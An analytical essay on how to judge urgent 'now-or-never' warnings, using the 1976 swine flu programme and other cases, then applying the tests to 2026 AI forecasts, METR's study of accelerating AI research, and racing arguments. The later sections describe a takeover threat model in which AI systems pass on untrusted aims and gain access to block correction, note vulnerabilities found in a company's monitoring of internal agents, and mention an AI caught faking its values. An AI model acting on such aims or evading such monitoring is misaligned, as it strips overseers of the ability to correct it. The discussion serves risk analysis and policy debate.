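In mid-2023, soon after many leading scientists and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI, some people who shared their concern worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, by about 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. They would remember the warnings as an embarrassment, like *The Limits to Growth*, just as the real danger approached. Politicians who had spoken up once would be reluctant to do it again.

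Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the warnings had been silly. A third group thought that impressive but apparently harmless products would make the public less willing to believe in the danger. The groups disagreed about whether audiences judge a warning by how much the technology has improved or by whether the harm has occurred.

So far there is little sign that concern about AI has collapsed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025, after two years without a catastrophe. But the question also covers worries about jobs and privacy, so people could have stopped believing warnings of extinction without changing their answer. AI was also a low priority, since hardly any Americans named technology as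 the country's top problem.

Kevin Roose described a true cry-wolf effect when he remarked that people had begun to discount AI safety advocates because the world hadn't ended. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, agrees that few outsiders take the warnings seriously but blames their tone. The essay's main example is the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in a long, carefully qualified post in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed this would be frantic, so a calm voice sounds insincere. Protesters who chain themselves to a company's gates may seem mad, but no one doubts their sincerity.

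The evidence for this is one writer's impressions, including an audience's laughter at a book talk by a critic of the AI industry. If the claim is right, advocates have a problem, because the qualifications that make a forecast accurate also make it less moving. Shlegeris's estimate implies an 80% chance that the year will pass without such a disruption. People who hear only that a researcher predicted disaster will probably call it a false alarm if none comes, even though he thought that was the most likely outcome.

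### Officials who have heard it before

Officials hear urgent appeals much more often than the public does. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert describes an advocate who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be finished in two or three years. Seifert answers that diplomats already hear from thousands of experts on dozens of causes, many with detailed forecasts of catastrophe if governments do not act within two to four years. Officials rely on a few close colleagues to decide what matters, and they learn to resist outsiders who demand a sudden change of plan.

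On this account, officials can stop listening to an AI campaign that hasn't missed a deadline, because other campaigns have used up their attention. Seifert thinks the main obstacle to regulation and international agreements is that key people lack a clear idea of the threats and possible solutions, not that they are too calm. An advocate should therefore offer help with an official's next step, such as getting a proposal approved the following week.

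Seifert draws on experience rather than data. Patience is also risky if the deadline is real, because building trust with an official may take longer than the two or three years the advocate believes are left. Seifert accepts that most institutions change course only after a shock, but a shock may come too late if the danger has to be prevented the first time.

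## What distinguishes a credible urgency argument from a habitual or motivated one?

Officials who hear from thousands of worried experts need a way to choose among them. Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism policy at the White House before the attacks of September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, who heads an intelligence firm, proposed one in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They wrote about experts who correctly predicted a disaster but were ignored by officials, and called them Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

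### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy started from disasters that an ignored expert had foreseen. According to The Washington Times (2017), these included Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. They drew up 24 factors from what the cases had in common, sorted them into four groups and called the result the Cassandra coefficient.

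| Component | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have other plans; they cannot follow the data |
| The person warning | A recognised expert who relies on data and feels a duty to speak, often with an off-putting manner |
| The critics | They reject the warning without disputing the data, or have a stake in its being false |

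The user scores each component as high, medium, low or absent. Nobody can calculate the coefficient as a number. Garber (2017) observes in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that Clarke and Eddy rely on the analyst's own judgement of the factors.

Clarke told Big Think that the scheme can help show "who's right and who's Chicken Little". But many of the factors only explain why officials ignore warnings. If nobody in a government is responsible for floods, officials will neglect both true and false flood warnings. Some factors could mislead the user. As Clarke complains, people dismiss asteroid strikes because they have never seen one, but most unprecedented disasters predicted for next year won't happen then.

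The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Clarke and Eddy looked for traits shared by people who turned out to be right, which doesn't show how many people with the same traits were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of those who correctly predict a disaster are recognised experts with data and a sense of duty, as are 80% of those who predict one wrongly. Finding these traits then multiplies the odds that a warning is true by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. William Paddock, an agronomist writing about food, would probably have scored well on these traits when he wrongly forecast famines for 1975.

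A reader commenting on Clarke's Pennsylvania Gazette article *Cultivating Cassandras* pointed out that anyone could forecast a severe downturn for every major city and be right about a few. AIER, an American economic research institute, has made a similar objection to Michael Lewis's books about outsiders who foresaw disasters.

An investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor tried the coefficient on the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the successes in Clarke and Eddy's book. The investor scored the person warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so a true warning would have received fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might have scored it differently, but a scheme whose results depend so much on who uses it can't settle an argument. The investor also ignores most warnings about particular companies, because thousands of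 competent people make them and the true ones are too hard to tell from the false ones.

Clarke is right to ask what critics dispute. He was impressed that critics of the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than the IPCC does, never called Hansen's data wrong. But they did object to his conclusions, and a forecaster can draw wrong conclusions from accurate data, as Paul Ehrlich did from his population figures.

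A listener can ask seven more specific questions about a now-or-never claim. Each would have helped people judge some past claims but can also mislead.

### Does something in particular close the window?

An advocate should be able to name what will make the action stop working if it is delayed. In the American swine flu scare of 1976, officials could do this well for one decision but much less well for another. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the vaccine for the following winter. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that breeders would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, and production could not then have resumed for several months. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, therefore had a real deadline of about two weeks for ordering vaccine.

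But Sencer asked the government to decide at once both to make the vaccine and to give it to 213 million people. He called the situation "go or no go" in a memo described in *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 study of the programme. The decision to vaccinate could have waited, because vaccination could not begin before the summer. In a later chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that he should have separated the two decisions.

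Sencer did have a reason for vaccinating before the virus reappeared. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, infection took only days to cause illness, and air travellers could carry flu across the country. Leading sceptics later said that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. That might have been too slow, but officials had time to study the logistics. A real deadline for one action can easily make everything proposed with it seem equally urgent.

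### Can anyone check the date and the probability?

People can check whether a claim was right once its date has passed, and they can use its stated probability to judge how much a miss should count. Ross Anderson gave both when he put the chance of serious national disruption from the year 2000 problem at 5%.

Most members of the committee that advised Sencer privately put the chance of a flu pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures when they met on 10 March 1976. In his memo three days later, Sencer called the danger a "strong possibility". Two days after that, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans", as Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *Cooper Endorses*. Officials had gone from describing a possibility to predicting a certainty in five days, though nobody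 had learned anything new about the virus. Sencer and Millar later wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second fact listed in Sencer's memo was how many Americans that pandemic had killed.

However, an honest warning may have no date. Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that its levees were far too weak for a hurricane like Katrina, but he couldn't have known that one would come in 2005. A listener can ask for a yearly probability instead. If a storm of that strength had a 2% chance of striking each year (an invented figure), the city would have had a 45% chance of at least one within 30 years. People can use that estimate to decide whether to rebuild levees without knowing the year.

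### Has the estimate moved both ways?

Somebody who follows the evidence will sometimes find it reassuring. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. As chemists improved their measurements, it raised the figure to more than 16% in 1979 and cut it to 2–4% in 1984. People who only wanted to keep the public frightened would be unlikely to have published the 1984 figure. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole the following year, which shows that scientists can revise an estimate honestly and still move it in the wrong direction.

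Revising a claim can also hide its failure. In December 2010 the bank analyst Meredith Whitney predicted on *60 Minutes* that American states and cities would have 50 to 100 sizeable defaults, worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". She said people should worry about them within the next 12 months. *Municipal bond meltdown* (Cendrowski, 2011) reports that defaults in 2011 came to less than $1 billion.

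Halfway through that year, Whitney said that "absolutely nothing" about her thesis had changed. But according to InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney 'not even close' as muni defaults down 60%*, she also said she had meant only that defaults would start within 12 months. She then denied having given a precise estimate for any specific period. Mysak (2011), in *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*, compared that denial with her original words. She had changed her claim while denying any change. Norman Borlaug, by contrast, restated his old forecast about food and explained why he no longer held it.

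Forecasters find it harder to disguise a revision if they have said beforehand what would prompt one. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on the flu committee, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg considered his question the best substitute for explicit probabilities, which the doctors disliked giving. Without an answer, President Ford had no agreed reason to change course when swine flu failed to appear that summer.

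### Who else agrees?

Agreement is strongest as evidence when it comes from people who would prefer the claim to be false. DuPont disputed the case against CFCs for years, but in March 1988, days after an international panel reported further ozone losses, the company said it would stop making them. This was better evidence than another environmental group's support, but it was imperfect because DuPont was developing substitutes and a ban would create a market for them.

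Most of the people who reviewed the swine flu plan were flu and public health specialists, and some had other reasons to like it. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne was keen to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, saw a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology", a field he thought other scientists undervalued. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that competent scientists from outside the flu field check the reasoning in such cases.

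Advice to wait needs checking too, because an organisation that can't carry out a remedy has its own reason to advise patience. In 1976 the World Health Organization advised its members to "wait and see", and *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) found that the main reason was the limited amount of vaccine its member states could make. A sceptic therefore can't simply cite the advice as an independent body's judgment that the danger was less pressing.

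### What does the warner stand to lose?

People who stand to lose something if they are wrong have a reason to be careful. Ehrlich risked money when he bet on metal prices, whereas the sender of a political email loses almost nothing by announcing a final deadline tonight and another tomorrow. Ehrlich lost his bet, so a willingness to take that risk suggests that people believe their claims but doesn't show that they are right.

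CDC staff were sincere in the same way. One of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that the programme offered the agency nothing "except trouble". People would be furious about delays if a pandemic came and would accuse the CDC of crying wolf if it didn't. The staff supported vaccination anyway because they believed that preventing disease was their job. The pandemic did not come, and in February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

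A listener should also compare what the speaker would lose by ignoring a real threat with what the speaker would lose by acting on a false alarm. Mathews thought no politician could face the voters after refusing to act on a "two or five percent" risk that came true. Acting on a false alarm seemed less dangerous to him. An official in that position will support action on weak evidence, so a listener can infer little about the threat from that support.

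### Would they want the remedy anyway?

If advocates wanted a policy before the emergency and would still want it without one, they may be using the emergency to win support for it. Nobody would have paid programmers to search old software for two-digit years if the year 2000 hadn't been coming. But Mathews recalled that he would have thought a flu programme desirable even if the risk had seemed remote.

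A person who has studied a danger for years may have good reasons for having a remedy ready before an emergency. In January 1976, before the swine flu outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. A member of the Surgeon General's staff sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government protected them against injury claims. Dismissing the CDC's proposal because it predated the emergency would have been a mistake. More informative tests are whether the remedy addresses the mechanism the advocate describes and whether a smaller measure would do the same job.

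### How good were their smaller predictions?

Clarke says that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before. This criterion usefully excludes people who announce one every year, but it also means that Cassandras have no earlier disaster predictions to check, so a listener has to examine their more ordinary forecasts. Hansen does well by this measure. In 1981 he and his colleagues wrote that warming caused by carbon dioxide should become distinguishable from natural variation by the end of the century, and it did.

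Whitney's reputation rested largely on one success, a 2007 warning about the bank Citigroup. InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis* (2018) suggests that this may have emboldened her to make the later forecast. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a single spectacular success can even be a bad sign. They examined three years of experts' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had won by going against the majority were the worst over the long term.

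If two crashes occur in 20 years, someone who predicts a crash every year will correctly call both but will be wrong the other 18 times. A forecaster who never predicts a crash will be wrong only twice, but is no use for warnings. A good record should therefore include some correct alarms as well as few false ones.

Skill at forecasting one thing may not carry over to another. In 2017 Clarke cited Hansen's view that the sea could rise by 5–9 metres in as little as 50 years. At an MIT event that year, reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke himself said it could rise by 6–9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would require an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year from 2017, and the sea is now rising by roughly half a centimetre a year. Hansen's success in predicting temperature is little evidence that ice sheets will raise the sea at 20 times the present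 rate, though they may well collapse faster as the world warms.

### When a deadline is worth acting on

A claim can do poorly on several of these tests and still justify action if the loss would be large and the remedy is cheap. Weather forecasters have used a rule for such choices since the 1950s. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Thompson, who advised people to protect themselves whenever the probability of bad weather exceeded the cost of protection divided by the possible loss. Murphy extended the rule in 1976 to cover protection that prevents only part of the loss. Applied to a now-or-never claim, it means acting if

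p × L × r > C

p is the chance that the deadline is real, L is the loss if people miss it, r is the share of that loss the action would avert (not the r in the urgency formula), and C is the cost of acting. The lowest p that justifies action is therefore C / (L × r).

The swine flu decision is an example, if we assume at first that the only alternative to vaccination was doing nothing. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They used a 10% chance of an epidemic and a vaccination cost of $1 per person, half for buying the vaccine and half for giving it. The total cost, C, for 213 million people is $213 million. If vaccination averted half the loss, the expected benefit would be 0.10 × $6 billion × 0.5, or $300 million, which exceeds the cost. The programme would be justified if the probability of an epidemic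 were at least $213 million / $3 billion, or about 7%.

The experts' private estimates were on both sides of that figure. At 2% the expected benefit is $60 million, less than a third of the cost, and at 20% it is $600 million, almost three times the cost. When Mathews asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero and thought that was enough, although on these numbers it was not.

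The assumption that vaccination would avert half the loss is also generous, since only about a fifth of Americans received the vaccine. More would surely have got vaccinated if people had started falling ill. In their own more detailed analysis, Schoenbaum and his colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everybody would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted.

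Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative to acting at once. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr studied people preparing for hurricanes, who receive a new forecast every six hours. At each forecast they can protect their property or wait for the next one, though preparation becomes more expensive as the storm approaches. Regnier and Harr therefore subtract the value of waiting from the expected benefit of acting now.

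In 1976, officials could have waited by making the vaccine but giving it only if swine flu reappeared. With a 10% chance of that, the expected cost of waiting is about $117 million, which is $96 million less than vaccinating everyone immediately. Waiting would then have been better as long as the delayed vaccine averted at least 34% of the loss, compared with 50% for immediate vaccination. Officials needed an estimate of that share far more than stories about 1918.

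The rule stops working if L has no limit, because an advocate can name a loss big enough to outweigh C however small p is. If r is one half and C is $213 million, a loss of $1 quadrillion would justify acting on a probability of about 1 in 2 million. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero would justify acting, even for campaigns with opposite demands. One group could demand a ban on a technology because it might destroy humanity, while another could demand its rapid development because it might prevent extinction from another cause.

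Stallones reasoned this way about swine flu. He considered four outcomes, pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a programme, and counted only a pandemic without a programme as damage to public health. Neustadt and Fineberg remark that he treated health as an absolute value, one that nothing could outweigh. To avoid this, a listener should ask for a finite loss, require evidence for p and r that doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and apply the same standards to disasters that the remedy might cause. For human extinction, even a finite L is enormous, so the decision depends heavily on whether anyone can give good reasons for putting p at one in ten rather than one in ten million.

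Stallones also left out harm from the programme itself, which belongs in C. Investigators found 532 people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, after recent swine flu vaccination. Some would have developed it anyway. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) put the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. That implies roughly 400 extra cases among the 45 million people vaccinated, and about 2,000 if the whole country had been.

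Sencer and Millar argue that a spreading pandemic would have made this risk look small, and they are probably right. But they also call the risk of unnecessary costs in a mass vaccination campaign "minimal", citing only the programme's direct cost of $137 million. Other emergency programmes, such as India's sterilisation campaign, have done much more harm. A warning alone can also do damage, as when Whitney's forecast was followed by a sharp rise in cities' borrowing costs.

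A false alarm may also make later warnings less useful, though the evidence for this is mixed. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models warnings that only a proportion of people, q, obey. If protection would prevent the whole loss, a warning saves q × (pL − C) on average, where p is the probability of the loss without protection, L is its size, and C is the cost of protection. If one false alarm lowers q from 80% to 60%, every later warning with the same p, L and C is worth a quarter less. The people deciding whether to sound the first alarm should take that reduction into account.

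## How do today's urgency arguments about AI fare on these tests?

People who say that time is short to act on AI usually make several claims at once, about when machines will be able to do AI research on their own, whether people could regain control after that, how long politicians will pay attention, and whether a rival will get there first if anybody waits. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others, and a listener can accept one without the rest.

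### A superhuman researcher in 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

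The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, based on an index Anthropic compiles from its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned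 to such tests than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI itself caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. If progress is g times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is

a = 1 + s(g − 1)

With g = 1.9 and s = 0.8, a is about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this value is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had found overall progress well behind the scenario.

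METR's 80% figure is open to challenge. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but researchers also use compute for experiments before a big training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%.

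The distinction matters for a forecast because growth that depends on extra computers slows when the company cannot get more of them. This is true even if AI counts as the cause of the acceleration because it was the reason for buying the computers. With s = 0.5, the speed-up due to AI falls from 1.7 to 1.45. Also using the 1.4 figure for all developers' models lowers it to 1.2.

### Six methods and one company

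Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn these figures into dates.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
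| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| The forecasters' own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but most of the methods start from figures about Anthropic, and two can use the same staff estimates. An error in those figures would shift several dates at once. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can sustain explosive growth, which is much of what people dispute.

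The last row has a further problem. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model implied a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Anyone who trusted the model completely would start from odds of at least 24 to 1 against, and would need evidence at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to raise the chance to one half. METR's measurement, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, is hardly that strong.

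So the forecasters must have stopped trusting their model, and they largely say so. They looked for why it had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. Oddly, they still kept the rare runs that matched the surprise and used them to produce the earliest date in the table. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. February 2027 deserves the least weight of the six dates, though their overall forecast doesn't depend on it. They had published quickly because of "the urgency of the topic", and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

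Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take for AI to have doubled the pace of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose methods supplied half of past progress. To double the total without faster growth in training runs, methods would have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty.

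Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.04 to 4 times. The tools have improved since then, but the gap is a reason not to treat the staff's estimate as independent confirmation.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR thought much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

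Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of the more alarming findings, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models count against that reading.

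The remaining evidence is testimony, and METR is a fairly credible source. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A finding is more credible when it contradicts what the source expected. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks people who were should ask why they had discounted similar statements from inside the companies.

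Anthropic's public description of the speed-up from AI was, if anything, too cautious, although sceptics usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating. In August the company called the speed-up large but still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

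The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. A company has an obvious reason to conclude that it is just under its own limit. Anthropic wrote in its November share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let somebody outside METR and Anthropic check the reasoning.

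### The forecast against the tests

The capability forecast does well on several of the tests. It has a date and a probability, and the forecasters have revised it in both directions and explained why. It does less well on independence, since so much depends on one company's data. It may also be hard to check, because a superhuman researcher would first appear inside a company that might not announce it. A reasonable outsider could take the 2027 date as a serious possibility without thinking it likely.

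### Whether control would be lost for good

If the date is right, Lifland and colleagues still need to explain why people could not act in 2028 or 2029 instead. They think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher aims its developers can trust. If a company then uses that AI to design more capable systems, the AI could pass on its own aims faster than people can check them. At some point the new systems would have enough access, money or influence to stop anyone correcting them. Any of these steps might not happen. The forecasters propose pausing or slowing development before the first step, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

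They also describe a simpler way for the window to narrow. If an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A government that acts a year late can still order its own companies to stop, but it can't undo the theft. This is easier to believe than a machine that outwits everybody, because it requires only ordinary espionage. But it supports a weaker "never", since China could still sign a late agreement, though it would be harder to reach.

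The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and organisations slowly learning to use them. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades for similar reasons, and to arrive most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

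They also distinguish capability from power. However clever a system is, it can do damage only with the access people give it. Before anyone trusts it with important decisions, it will normally have to prove itself in less important ones, where people would notice dangerous behaviour. Organisations can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, and install the AI equivalent of circuit breakers, even without solving the problem of AI's aims. On this view, there are many later chances to act, and a drastic measure now could do more harm than good, for instance by concentrating the technology in a few hands.

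The electricity comparison is strong for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies. Anthropic doesn't have to persuade a cautious customer to use AI in its research, because it is both the developer and the user. It can also use a model internally before releasing it. If the dangerous steps happen inside AI companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a system confined to a laboratory still has to gain power outside it. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

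Much therefore depends on whether companies actually restrict and monitor the systems they use internally. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, as Bot Mutiny also reports. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Optimists can point out that people found the vulnerabilities in time, while pessimists can reply that the company was already relying on the monitoring system that had them.

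Urgency, p(1 − r), depends heavily on r, the share of its value that late action would keep. For somebody who takes the 2027 date seriously, p, the chance that the window closes, might be one half. If late action would keep hardly any of its value (r = 0.1), urgency is then 0.45. If ordinary controls still worked fairly well (r = 0.8), it is only 0.10. Both values of r are invented, and the choice between them changes the answer more than fourfold. The METR study bears on p, but nobody has a comparable measurement of r.

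### A short period of attention

In mid-2026 the head of a think tank that briefs officials on AI argued that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had gotten policymakers' attention, but only briefly, and that they were worried about the wrong risks. Advocates had to reach them before something irreversible happened, the writer said: "it's now or potentially never". The writer admitted to having "skin in this game" and told readers to discount the argument accordingly.

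The writer deserves credit for that admission, but still wants organisations working on AI governance to move people from research into advocacy. By one estimate, the United States has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate in the field, and the writer would like equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. An advocate would probably want this shift even if the issue weren't urgent.

The writer's own figures also suggest that the opportunity is growing. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate it would reach about 180 within a year. It can't keep doubling for long, and public discussion is weak evidence of commitment, since only about three members had proposed legislation on the subject. Still, the growth is hard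 to reconcile with the claim that the chance is about to vanish. Fortune's history of AI warnings, in which the same message kept finding a larger audience, is also hard to reconcile with that claim.

The case for starting early is stronger than the case for a deadline. The writer thinks officials need to hear the same thing from several independent people before they take it seriously, and cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved opinions by only about 0.08 standard deviations. People also need preparation to recognise a warning sign. Many safety researchers had said that catching an AI faking its values would be a moment to shut everything down, but when Anthropic published an experiment of that kind, experts spent days arguing about whether it counted. If persuasion is this slow, advocates should begin well before a crisis and expect to continue long after one burst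 of interest.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes advanced AI fairly seriously, fears that governments in a hurry will lock in the wrong rules. The think tank's head replies that this is the smaller danger if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two. That may be right, but the figure comes from the argument about loss of control. Growing interest among politicians is not evidence for it, so the political argument can be no stronger than the argument about loss of control.

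### The rival who will not wait

Companies and governments can use the same near dates to argue for going faster. They say that if a rival builds a superhuman researcher first, its lead may become permanent, so the only safe course is to build one first. This is a complete now-or-never claim, with a threshold, a date, a reason why later would be too late and a remedy. Unlike most deadlines, though, this one moves closer when people act on it, because each side takes the other's haste as evidence that it must hurry.

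Fear of a rival has misled governments before. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States kept building missiles even though it was ahead. Similarly, many scientists had joined the atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but the project continued. If people still want to race after their rival has dropped out, they had other reasons for racing too.

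Sometimes the rival is real, and then the decision can be written out. Let c be the chance that people keep control of AI if the leader races, and C the higher chance if all the developers slow down. Let k be the chance that the rivals slow down if the leader does. Let v be how good a rival's success would be compared with the leader's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the leader slows down alone, assume that the rival wins and is no better at keeping control. Slowing down is then the better choice if

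kC + (1 − k)cv > c

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 19% under a strong international agreement (his earlier estimate was 7%). The chance of avoiding a takeover is therefore 0.55 in the first case (c) and 0.81 in the second (C). If a rival's success would be half as good as one's own (v = 0.5), slowing down is better when k is above about 51%. If it would be nearly as good (v = 0.9), k only has to be above about 17%. But if AI is easy to control (say, c = 0.95 and C = 0.99), k must exceed 92% even when v is 0.5.

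The argument for racing is therefore strongest for people who think AI is quite safe, and it is a poor fit for a company that says the technology might kill everyone. People who make the argument also tend to assume that k is zero. That is a claim about how other governments and companies would respond, and it needs evidence. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR's staff were at Anthropic that month, measuring how much faster the company was going. His call is some evidence that a leading developer would join an agreement, but it is no evidence that the developer would stop before others did.

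Two further points weaken the case for racing. If China can steal the recipe, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a faster American company gives China a better recipe to steal, and its lead may be short. Winning may also benefit the public less than it benefits the winner. According to Astral Codex Ten, Lifland's team expects that even AI that does what its developers want would by default leave power with fewer than a hundred technology owners and American officials.

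### Reconsidering in 2028

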